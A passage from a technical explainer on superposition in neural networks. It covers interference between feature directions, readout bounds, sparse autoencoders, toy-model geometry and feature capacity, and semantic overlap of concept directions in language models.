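| f₁ and f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU reading of f₁ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | p |
| 1 and 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | p + ½ |
| 0 and 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | p − ½ |
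| 1 and 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | p |

The ReLU readout fails only when both features are present, so its average squared error is p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), which makes R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The linear readout explains exactly half of the variance for every p. When p is small, nearly all of the error and the variance comes from inputs with exactly one feature present, where the readout is off by about ½. Making the features rarer reduces both in the same proportion, so R² doesn't improve.

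Sharing the dimension gives a lower squared error than giving it to f₁ alone if p is below 1/3. Dropping f₂ and always guessing its average adds a squared error of p(1 − p), while sharing with the ReLU readout adds 2p².

Linear probes can also understate what a layer represents. In this example, h is positive exactly when f₁ is present alone, so a simple threshold would detect that case. But a linear probe fitted to this layer would get an R² of only 0.5 for each feature, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the layer represents both poorly.

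### Three features in a plane

Three directions at 120° in a plane have an overlap of −½ between each pair. Suppose that feature strengths are never negative and that a ReLU follows each reading. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the network recovers all three strengths exactly for any t.

When two features are active at strength t, each reduces the other's reading to t/2, and the third feature's reading is −t. The ReLU readout identifies the right two features but gives half their strength. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out, and no readout can distinguish them from an empty input. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes h, so every activation vector in this layer corresponds to infinitely many combinations of strengths.

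A better readout can still recover two features. It subtracts the smallest of the three readings from all three and multiplies the results by 2/3. For two features of strength t, the readings t/2, t/2 and −t become 3t/2, 3t/2 and 0, and then t, t and 0. This works whenever at least one of the three features is absent, because it gives the combination of strengths with the lowest total that fits the readings. With the same directions, twice as many features can be active at once and still be recovered.

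Separation between pairs of directions therefore does not guarantee recovery, because larger groups of well-separated directions can still cancel. If two different lists of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same h, then subtracting one list from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. So if no group of at most 2k directions can cancel, each h comes from at most one such list. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* uses this result in biology. In the plane, no two of the three directions cancel, so one active feature is always recoverable, even if its strength may be negative. Two active features are always recoverable only if negative strengths are ruled out, because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃ means that features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the same h as feature 3 at strength −1.

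### What reduces the error

Sparsity reduces cross-talk because fewer active features contribute to it. Typical cross-talk grows with the square root of the number of active features, so quadrupling that number doubles the typical error. A layer that works well on ordinary inputs can therefore fail when unusually many features are active.

For d independent features of equal variance σ² in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues show that every linear readout has a total squared error of at least σ²(d − m). The features' total variance is dσ², so the average R² cannot exceed m/d, however sparse the features are. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 0.4%. But a rare feature can have a low R² and still be readable, because it varies so little across inputs. A feature present on one input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, whereas cross-talk of about 0.16 has an average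 square of 0.024, about 240 times as large. A reading near 1 is still easy to tell from one near 0. Claims about whether features are "linearly readable" can therefore conflict simply because some are based on squared error over all inputs and others on whether each reading is close enough.

A ReLU removes negative cross-talk from the readings of absent features. Elhage and colleagues point out that this makes negative overlaps harmless on inputs with only one active feature, which helps explain why their small networks tended to learn them. But the ReLU can't restore a reading that cross-talk has lowered, and it discards feature values that are meant to be negative.

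Subtracting a constant before the ReLU (a negative bias) also removes small positive cross-talk. In the example with typical cross-talk of 0.16, a bias of −0.3 sets about 97% of the readings for absent features to zero. But it lowers a reading of 1 to 0.7, and it removes features weaker than 0.3 unless cross-talk raises their readings above 0.3.

Longer feature vectors can make up for the lost strength. Gurnee and colleagues use this to store any number n of on-off features in two dimensions, as long as no two are ever active together. They space the feature vectors evenly around a circle whose radius α satisfies α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1, and set the bias to −α²cos(2π/n). The active feature then has a value of exactly 1, its two neighbours have a value of 0, and all the others have negative values, which the ReLU sets to 0.

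For 100 features, the radius is about 22.5 and the bias about −506. The active feature's raw reading is 507 and its neighbours' are 506, so the code depends on a difference of 1. A disturbance of 0.05 in h can change a reading by more than that. A feature at half strength disappears, and if two neighbouring features are active together, each reads 507 after the bias is added, instead of 1.

The network can also learn readout weights vᵢ that differ from the feature direction wᵢ. Such a readout is called untied, and one with vᵢ = wᵢ is called tied. When questions never occur, an untied readout with weights (1, −0.75) recovers French exactly in the two-neuron layer. This weight vector has length 1.25, so it can amplify a residual by up to 25%.

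With more independent features than dimensions, an untied linear readout cannot remove all the interference. If the directions cover the space evenly (a tight frame), the features have equal variance, and there is no residual, the best untied readout is the tied readout multiplied by m/d, the ratio of dimensions to features. Its squared error is m/d times that of the tied readout. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the squared error therefore falls by a factor of ten, but a feature of strength 1 contributes a signal of only 0.1. The cross-talk shrinks by the same factor, so present and absent features are no easier to tell apart.

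Untied readouts also change which overlaps matter. Interference depends on vᵢ · wⱼ, so the feature directions need not be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues show this with a construction that uses nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂, …, and two more, a and b, that are nearly perpendicular to them and to each other. Feature i has the vector cᵢ + 3a and the readout weights cᵢ + 3b. Any two feature vectors have an overlap of about 0.9 because they share the part 3a, but that part barely affects the readouts. Each feature's vector has an overlap of only about 0.1 with its own readout.

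So feature directions don't have to be quasi-orthogonal for features to be read linearly. But the construction needs long vectors, and the small leftover overlaps grow with their length. Garg and colleagues prove that as the lengths approach 1 and the permitted error approaches zero, each readout must line up with its feature's direction, and different features' directions must become perpendicular. Their result also applies to sparse autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder often have different weights for the same latent. Researchers have wondered which weights give the feature's "true" direction. The decoder's can be the direction for writing the feature, and the encoder's the direction for reading it.

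### The width that one linear readout needs

Vompa's formula allows rare combinations of features to fail. Garg and colleagues instead require a single linear readout to keep its error below ε for every feature and every combination of up to k active features, with strengths anywhere between −1 and 1. They prove that a width proportional to k² log(d)/ε² is enough.

The construction keeps the coherence below ε/k, so the worst-case cross-talk kμ stays below ε. The random sets of directions described earlier achieve this coherence at the stated width. For a million features, ten active at a time and a tolerance of 0.5, the coherence must be 0.05, and adding directions one at a time is guaranteed to produce a million of them at a width of about 11,600. With 100 active features, the same guarantee needs about 1.16 million dimensions, more than the million needed to make all the directions perpendicular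 and remove the interference entirely.

Could a better arrangement or an untied readout avoid the k²? The Welch bound already shows that no proof based on kμ can avoid it when features far outnumber dimensions, but some other method might. Garg and colleagues rule out most of the possible improvement by proving that, for a fixed tolerance, the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(d/k). Their argument has four steps:

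1. Make a table of the dot products vᵢ · wⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, or single features would be misread, and its rank is at most m.
2. If m is too small, Alon's bound on such tables shows that every group of about d/(4k) features contains a pair with an entry larger than ε/k off the diagonal.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are many such pairs. In particular, some feature receives more than ε/k of interference from each of at least 2k others.
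4. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. Activating those k features together produces an error above ε.

The lower bound also requires ε to exceed √5·k^1.5/√d. For a million features and a tolerance of ε = 0.5, the bound applies only up to k = 36.

With k and ε fixed, the number of features a linear readout can read grows exponentially with the width. But for a fixed number of features, doubling how many are active together requires nearly four times the width.

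The lower bound for on-off features still applies with a bias and a ReLU, because these operations never reverse the order of two readings. If the output is positive exactly when the feature is present, the raw reading must already be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a threshold on the raw reading would work too. This fits with the one-dimensional example, in which the ReLU greatly reduced the average squared error but could not recover both features when they were present together.

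### Sparse optimisation

The bounds change if the readout can use more computation on each input. Many lists of feature strengths could produce h, and compressed sensing chooses among them by using the fact that few features are active. The most direct method is to find the list with the fewest nonzero entries, but this is computationally impractical in general. Basis pursuit instead finds the list with the smallest total absolute strength, which linear programming can do efficiently. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every list with up to k nonzero strengths, using a width proportional to only k log(d/k).

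The usual condition on the directions is the restricted isometry property. If W is the matrix of feature directions, the property requires the squared length of Wf to be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of f, for every list f with at most 2k nonzero strengths. According to Vompa, a δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, guarantees recovery, and small noise then causes only a small error. The property applies to whole groups of directions, so it rules out the cancellation seen in the plane. Random directions satisfy it with high probability, but a trained network's directions may not.

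Coherence, written μ, gives a cruder guarantee. Under a theorem by Elad, quoted in *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data*, any explanation with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features is the sparsest one possible. At a coherence of 0.1, the theorem covers explanations with up to five active features. In 4,096 dimensions, with far more features than dimensions, the Welch bound keeps the coherence above about 1/64, so the theorem covers at most 32 active features.

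Basis pursuit does much better than this in practice. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested sparse optimisation on artificial data and found a sharp transition to near-perfect recovery at a width consistent with about 2k ln(d/k). If that formula holds at the scale of the running example, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features would compare as follows:

| Readout | Features active together | What the number means |
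|---|---|---|
| One linear readout, any combination | 5 | Suitable directions exist for which every reading is within 0.5 |
| One linear readout, random directions | 26 | For a combination chosen independently of the directions, all readings are within 0.5 with 99% probability |
| Sparse optimisation, random directions | about 250 | Nearly exact recovery without noise, extrapolated from experiments |

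The first two numbers are guarantees rather than maximums, and the three rows have different standards of success. Even so, the number of usable features clearly depends heavily on the readout, and we can infer little about one kind of readout from a limit for another.

### Trained encoders fall short

Sparse optimisation requires known feature directions and a new optimisation for every input. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and replaces the optimisation with a fixed one-step encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this is faster, but the encoder's output may differ from the best sparse explanation. This difference is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder must have a gap even where compressed sensing could recover the features,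 and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) attributes this to the encoder's simplicity.

In the artificial tests of *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, sparse autoencoders scored only 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true features, and making them wider did not fix this. The directions they learned were also part of the problem, because replacing the encoder with sparse optimisation while keeping those directions did not close the gap to a method that learned its own.

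Results on real networks are more mixed. Vompa compared a one-step encoder with two encoders that repeatedly correct their estimates. One adjusts all the feature strengths together in each round, and the other, matching pursuit, finds one feature at a time and subtracts it from h. On the image model CLIP, the one-step encoder's reconstructions had an R² of 0.70, and those of the other two reached about 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all three had an R² of 0.999, so Vompa also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The loss rose by 0.100 with the one-step encoder, 0.041 with matching pursuit, and 0.132 with 16 rounds of joint adjustment. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely strong features in the language model, which distort the estimates of weaker ones unless they are subtracted first.

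A transformer might perform this kind of correction itself, since several layers can carry out steps that one layer cannot. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this. If trained models do, they could use features packed too densely for a one-step encoder to recover, but Vompa leaves open how much language models do this.

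## How training arranges feature directions

Many arrangements of feature directions are geometrically possible, and training determines which one a network has. Elhage and colleagues studied this in the small networks they used to demonstrate superposition in 2022. Later work has kept the basic trade-off they described but suggests that several details are specific to their set-up.

### The toy model

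The network compresses a list of d feature strengths into m numbers and then rebuilds the list. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature has a random strength between 0 and 1. A small p therefore means sparse data. The network computes h = Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions, and its output, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), is a tied readout. Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimise the average of

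‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖².

Elhage and colleagues also multiplied each feature's squared error by an importance Iᵢ, because some features matter more to a task than others. A floppy-ear detector, for example, is very useful to a network that distinguishes dog breeds. If the network drops a feature, the feature's direction shrinks to zero and its bias settles at the feature's average value, which is the best constant guess.

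In the experiment with two dimensions and five features of decreasing importance, dense data (p = 1) left room for only two features. With sparser data, the network stored more:

- At p = 0.2, the four most important features formed two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the fifth.
- At p = 0.1, all five features formed a pentagon.

A network with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. On dense data, it stored only the five most important features. As the data became sparser, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones last. Without the final ReLU, the network stored only those top five at every level of sparsity.

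The reason is visible in the loss for an input with one active feature of strength 1. Summed over which feature is active, it is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss due to interference. Without the ReLU, every overlap, positive or negative, adds to the second sum, and storing more features than dimensions never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU and no positive bias, negative overlaps add nothing to the second sum. They do harm only when several features are active at once, and such inputs become rarer relative to those with one active feature as p falls.

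### Abrupt changes

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second a lower or equal importance I. The network can drop the second feature or store both in opposite directions. Dropping it and guessing its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4), which is I times the feature's variance. In an opposite pair, errors occur only when both features are active, and each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of that smaller strength averages 1/6, so sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better when

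p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

For equally important features, the threshold is about 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important, it is 0.16. (For the on-off features considered earlier, it was 1/3, so the boundary depends on how feature strengths vary as well as on how often features occur.)

At the threshold the two options have the same loss, so the lowest achievable loss changes continuously, but the best length for the second feature's direction jumps from 0 to 1. This is a first-order phase change, like the melting of ice. Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting. The results fell into regions where the second feature was absent, shared the dimension or occupied it alone, with fairly sharp boundaries between them.

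In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases, and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another instead of jumping. He also found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed. When the data are dense and both features are important, both can have weights near 0.71 with the same sign, so the network outputs half their sum as its estimate of each. The missing bias seems to matter here. At p = 1 and equal importance, this arrangement has a loss of 1/12, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 1/3 because the network then always outputs zero for it. With a bias, the network could output the dropped feature's average instead, which would also give a loss of 1/12.

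Larger arrangements can switch abruptly too. Five equally important features with p = 0.05 form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the other four moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs that left out the rare feature.

Training did not always find the best solution. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the loss, did not move easily between the pentagon and the pairs, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that the phase diagrams show the arrangements training reached, which may not be the best possible.

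### Feature capacity

A feature that shares space has something between no dimension and a full one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure this fraction by the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so the capacity is 1 if wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction and smaller if it overlaps any of them. A dropped feature has capacity 0. Elhage and colleagues had earlier defined the same quantity and called it "dimensionality".

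In the two-neuron layer from earlier, French has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. Question has 1/(1 + 0.64), or about 0.61, and dogs has 1/(1 + 0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5. The total is 1.85, slightly below the two dimensions available. For the regular shapes that appeared in the toy model, the capacities are:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Capacity of each feature |
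|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 2/4) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 0.309 twice and −0.809 twice | 1/(1 + 0.191 + 1.309) = 2/5 |

In each row, the features divide the dimensions equally among themselves with nothing left over. No arrangement can do better, because the capacities never add up to more than m:

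1. Let gᵢ be column i of the Gram matrix, which lists the dot products of wᵢ with all d directions. Its i-th entry is ‖wᵢ‖², and its squared length is the denominator of Cᵢ. So Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between gᵢ and the i-th coordinate axis of d-dimensional space.
2. The Gram matrix has rank at most m, so all the columns gᵢ lie in one subspace with r dimensions, where r ≤ m.
3. The squared cosine between an axis and a vector in that subspace cannot exceed the squared length of the axis's projection onto the subspace.
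4. The squared lengths of the projections of all d axes add up to r. To see this, choose r perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Each has squared entries that add up to 1, and together these entries make up the squared lengths of the projections.

The total capacity is therefore at most r, and so at most m.

Like the total squared overlap, capacity doesn't indicate whether directions are quasi-orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, 8,192 features have a capacity of 1/2 each whether they form opposite pairs that are perpendicular to one another or the spread-out Hadamard arrangement. Capacity also doesn't measure how accurately a network can read a feature, because it leaves out how often features are active and what the readout does.

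### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity to see which arrangements training favours when all features are alike. The features' capacities clustered at a few fractions. Over a wide range of sparsity, most features had capacity 1/2 because they formed opposite pairs. Others had capacities that match features arranged in triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Some had 3/8, the capacity of eight features in three dimensions at the corners of a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°).

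These shapes sat in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five points spread over an ordinary sphere can form a triangular bipyramid, which has a triangle around the equator and a point at each pole. In the networks, three of the five features had a capacity of 2/3 and two had 1/2, rather than each having an equal 3/5 share of the three dimensions, because the bipyramid combines a triangle and an opposite pair in perpendicular subspaces. Elhage and colleagues compare this arrangement of features with the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons settle on a sphere.

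A standard fact about vectors helps explain why opposite pairs were so common. In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can have no positive dot products with one another, and m perpendicular opposite pairs reach that limit. A network can therefore represent up to 2m features without positive interference, but any more features make some unavoidable. Pentagons and antiprisms both have some positive interference, and in the pentagon solutions the networks offset it with slightly negative biases and slightly longer directions.

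In the toy networks, most pairs of features were exactly perpendicular and a few overlapped heavily, so the networks were not quasi-orthogonal in the sense of having many small overlaps. This arrangement reduces how often features interfere when they are rare. A feature in an opposite pair has interference only when its one partner is active, while one with thousands of small overlaps has a little on almost every input.

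The number of stored features also grew much more slowly than the number of available directions. At fixed sparsity, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the networks learned. Exponential growth requires the number of active features to stay fixed, but here each feature is active with probability p, so when twice as many are stored, twice as many are active at once. Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing to derive a limit on the number of features proportional to m/(p ln(1/p)), which is linear in the width m but rises steeply as features become rarer.

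Several outside researchers reproduced the main results, including Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI, who also found that the capacities clustered. The reproductions used the same kind of model, so they are evidence that the shapes are real in such models but don't show that they occur in others. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was "too elegant to be true" and probably partly specific to the toy model. In a later note, two of them reported that the shapes were cleaner when more features had to share the space and when training ran longer.

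### When sharing pays

Sparsity makes sharing worthwhile in the toy model, but Scherlis and colleagues found a more exact condition in a model they could solve on paper. Their network computes with features, whereas the toy model stores them and reads them back. It must output a single number, y = Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and it has only m neurons for d features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds the results and a bias.

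The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ is then the average of fᵢ⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions in which rare, large values account for more of the variance. With the best bias, the average squared error is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first part comes from giving features the wrong weight in the output. The second comes from unwanted products such as f₁f₂, which appear when a neuron squares a sum of two features. Only the first part grows with kurtosis, so at high kurtosis it can be worth accepting some unwanted products to represent more features.

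A single neuron can represent one or both of two features, each of importance 1. If it represents only one, the loss is κ − 1. If it represents both with the same squared weight n, the loss is 2(κ − 1)(1 − n)² + 4n². This loss is smallest at n = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where it equals 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). That is less than κ − 1 exactly when κ is above 3. Sharing the neuron reduces the loss from 8 to 3.2 at κ = 9, but raises it from 1 to about 1.33 at κ = 2.

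The same threshold applies to any number of features. Scherlis and colleagues show that interference affects this loss only through the capacities. If the length of each direction is always the best one for its capacity, then increasing Cᵢ reduces the loss at a rate of

2((κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2))².

When κ is above 3, this rate falls as Cᵢ grows, so returns diminish. The best allocation then gives each shared feature capacity until a little more would do as much good elsewhere. When κ is below 3, returns increase, and the best allocation gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest.

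When κ is above 3, a feature's importance determines whether it shares dimensions with others. Features with importance above some level λ each have their own dimension, those below 2λ/(κ − 1) have none, and those in between share. λ depends on how many dimensions are available. With κ = 9, for example, features with importance between λ/4 and λ share. The optimum therefore has the same three outcomes as the earlier experiments, but here a feature's capacity rises smoothly with its importance instead of jumping.

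Sparsity matters in this model because it raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values have mean 0 and kurtosis κ₀, its overall kurtosis is κ₀/p. Active values spread evenly around zero have a kurtosis of 1.8, so overall kurtosis passes the threshold of 3, and sharing becomes worthwhile, once p falls below 0.6. Superposition doesn't require sparsity in this model, because a feature that is always active can also exceed the threshold if it occasionally takes very large values.

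Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three neurons, and the results agreed well with the calculated phase diagram. Replacing the squaring function with a ReLU, or with the similar but smoother GeLU, changed the details but kept the sharp transition at low kurtosis and the region of sharing at high kurtosis.

### Why the two models form different shapes

In the quadratic model, all the features that shared space formed one large group instead of the small, separate polygons seen earlier.

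Scherlis and colleagues explain the difference by proving that when total capacity is exactly m, the features fall into blocks in perpendicular subspaces. Within each block, the feature vectors form a tight frame but may differ in length, so a feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length within that block. A network with one large block can divide capacity among its features in any proportion, but the division fixes their relative lengths. If the blocks are small, the network can scale each one separately, but the capacities in each must add up to a whole number, such as 2 for a triangle.

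In the quadratic model, the best squared lengths are proportional to capacity anyway, so using one large block does not raise the loss. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction model benefits from being able to scale small blocks. The sign of the overlaps probably matters too. The quadratic loss squares every overlap, so negative overlaps are no better than positive ones, and opposite pairs lose their advantage.

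A network should be easier to interpret if a layer has many small blocks, because one can rotate the layer's axes so that each involves only a few features. No rotation does this for a large block.

Both models assume that features are independent. The capacity limit holds without this assumption because it applies to any set of vectors. The kurtosis threshold depends on it, since the loss separates into the two sums above only if the features are independent. The regular polygons also require features that are about equally important and equally common. When Prieto and colleagues trained similar models on correlated features, they found clusters and cycles instead.

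Both losses are artificial too. The reconstruction model has to recover every feature's strength, while a language model has to predict text, so a feature is useful to it only if it improves those predictions. These choices clearly affect where the boundaries fall and which shapes appear, but there is a trade-off between representing more features and limiting interference whichever choices are made. Elhage and colleagues were similarly far more confident that superposition would generalise to real networks than that its geometry would.

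### Overlap when there is room to spare

In the cases so far, features share space because there are too many of them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can also share a neuron when there are enough neurons for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

The first write-up of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a version of the reconstruction model with no biases, at least as many neurons as features, and exactly one active feature per input. This version also uses L1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to every neuron. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all nonzero weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones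 vanish, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

In a network with d features and m neurons, two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and the neuron keeps representing both. A given pair has opposite signs on a shared neuron with probability 1/(2m), and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so training should produce about d²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

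For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range matched these predictions. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 for each feature, so widening the layer is an inefficient remedy. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also make them polysemantic.

When two features collide on one neuron, they point in exactly opposite directions, even though the layer has unused dimensions. The network can still recover both because they are never active together. Such a pair meets the strict definition of superposition, so strongly overlapping directions do not by themselves show that a network ran out of dimensions.

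It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because a shared neuron adds no loss if its features are never active together. A reader of the write-up predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were sometimes active together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data, but agreed that the effect needed measuring. The prediction seems right for common features, but training might take a very long time to separate rare ones because the loss from sharing is proportional to p².

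An L1 penalty on the hidden activations pushes each feature onto a single neuron, but it doesn't stop two features from sharing that neuron. This complicates an earlier report by Elhage and colleagues that the penalty easily removes superposition from their toy models, though with a higher loss.

Changing the starting point of training can also make neurons more likely to respond to a single feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn and colleagues started networks with biases that were negative on average and used no penalty. The neurons were about as likely to respond to a single feature as in the best network trained with L1 regularisation, and the loss was lower. The architecture and the task were the same, so the loss a network can reach does not by itself determine how it arranges its features.

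## When overlap reflects related meanings

In the accounts so far, overlap is an unwanted result of fitting many features into a layer, and a good arrangement keeps it small or puts it where a ReLU can remove it. An older view is that networks give related features similar directions, so the angles between them carry information. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, trace this view to a 1986 chapter in which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues valued distributed representations because they "automatically give rise to generalizations". Both views can be true of the same network, and which matters more depends largely on how features occur together in the data.

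### Helpful interference

The toy models mostly assumed independent features. Suppose instead that "December" and "Christmas" always occur together, at the same strength f. One dimension can represent both if each word has the weight 1/√2, or about 0.71. Together they give h = 1.41f, and reading either word back with the same weight gives 0.71 × 1.41f = f. Half of each reading is signal and half is interference from the other word, so both words are recovered exactly even though their directions have an overlap of 1. This fails only when one word appears alone, because both readings are then f/2, when they should be f for the word that is present and 0 for the other.

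Prieto and colleagues work out the general case. In a network without a ReLU, the best weights project the feature strengths onto their top m principal components, the directions in which the strengths vary most. If the strengths vary in no more than m directions, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference in the reading of feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ,

with strengths measured from their averages. The interference is then proportional to the signal and supplies exactly what a short feature direction leaves out. Prieto and colleagues use the term linear superposition for features in superposition that a linear decoder can recover.

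Sharing like this also uses smaller weights. The squared lengths of the directions add up to m, compared with d when each of the d features has a direction of length 1. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, therefore favours sharing.

### Reconstructing the words of Wikipedia

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used text from Wikipedia. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This "bag of words" ignores order and repetition. They used about 1.6 million of these bags to train the same kind of tied ReLU network that Elhage and colleagues had used. Every word is a known feature, so the researchers could check each one.

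The first, smaller experiment used 12 artificial features whose correlations run in a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a network without a ReLU does. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as it does with independent features. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

The arrangement of words in the Wikipedia networks also depended on the number of dimensions. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98 although no two were perpendicular. Seasonal words lay near their months, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". If a text mentioned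 all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

When "Christmas" appeared alone, its reading was only 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out samples that contained it, the other words brought the reading closer to 1. The effect was more extreme for the Beatles' surnames, whose R² was above 0.5 in ordinary text but near zero in isolation. When the usual context appeared without the word, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. The same feature can therefore benefit from helpful interference while the model filters out harmful interference.

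Here the network partly infers a word from its context, which works badly when the context is unusual. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed sensible clusters, so a meaningful position doesn't show that a layer stores the word accurately.

Linear superposition was also the less common mechanism. In a network with 800 dimensions, it accounted for the 522 most frequent words at an R² threshold of 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. The clusters and circles appeared again with different web text and in a two-layer transformer trained to record which words had occurred. However, both tasks reward guessing words from their neighbours. Prieto and colleagues also don't have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

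### Angles that match human associations

Kozlowski and Boutyline looked for meaningful angles in full-sized language models. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. The analysis covered 32 scales, with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale.

For each word, the researchers averaged a model's activation vectors over four prompts, such as a request to define the word. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the ten differences to get a semantic axis. They did this at one layer of Llama 3.2 3B and one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, and got similar results with two Qwen3 models.

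The words' positions along the axes agreed with the human ratings, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 across scales. The cosines between axes also predicted which scales were related in people's ratings. Three principal components accounted for over 45% of the variance of the axes in the smaller Llama model and over 33% in the larger one. Three components would account for about 9% of the variance of 32 perpendicular axes of equal length. If the axes are equally long, the observed percentages imply a root-mean-square cosine of at least about 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger, compared with about 0.018 and 0.011 for random directions.

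These overlaps affected the models' behaviour. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the models by scaling an axis to a third of the length of a word's activation vectors and adding it to them. They then asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Shifting a word along one axis also changed its ratings on other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the axes. This spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

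These results are good evidence that directions for everyday concepts overlap meaningfully, but they don't settle whether the underlying features do, so they don't necessarily contradict quasi-orthogonality. Kozlowski and Boutyline take the view that models use alignment to share information instead of keeping important features perpendicular. But an axis built from opposites may combine several features. "Beautiful minus ugly" probably includes a general good–bad component, and "soft minus hard" may include some of it too. If the two axes are e + a and e + b, where e, a and b are perpendicular and equally long, their cosine is 0.5 even though the three underlying features don't overlap. Steering along one axis would still affect the other, because both contain e.

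### Days and months in a circle

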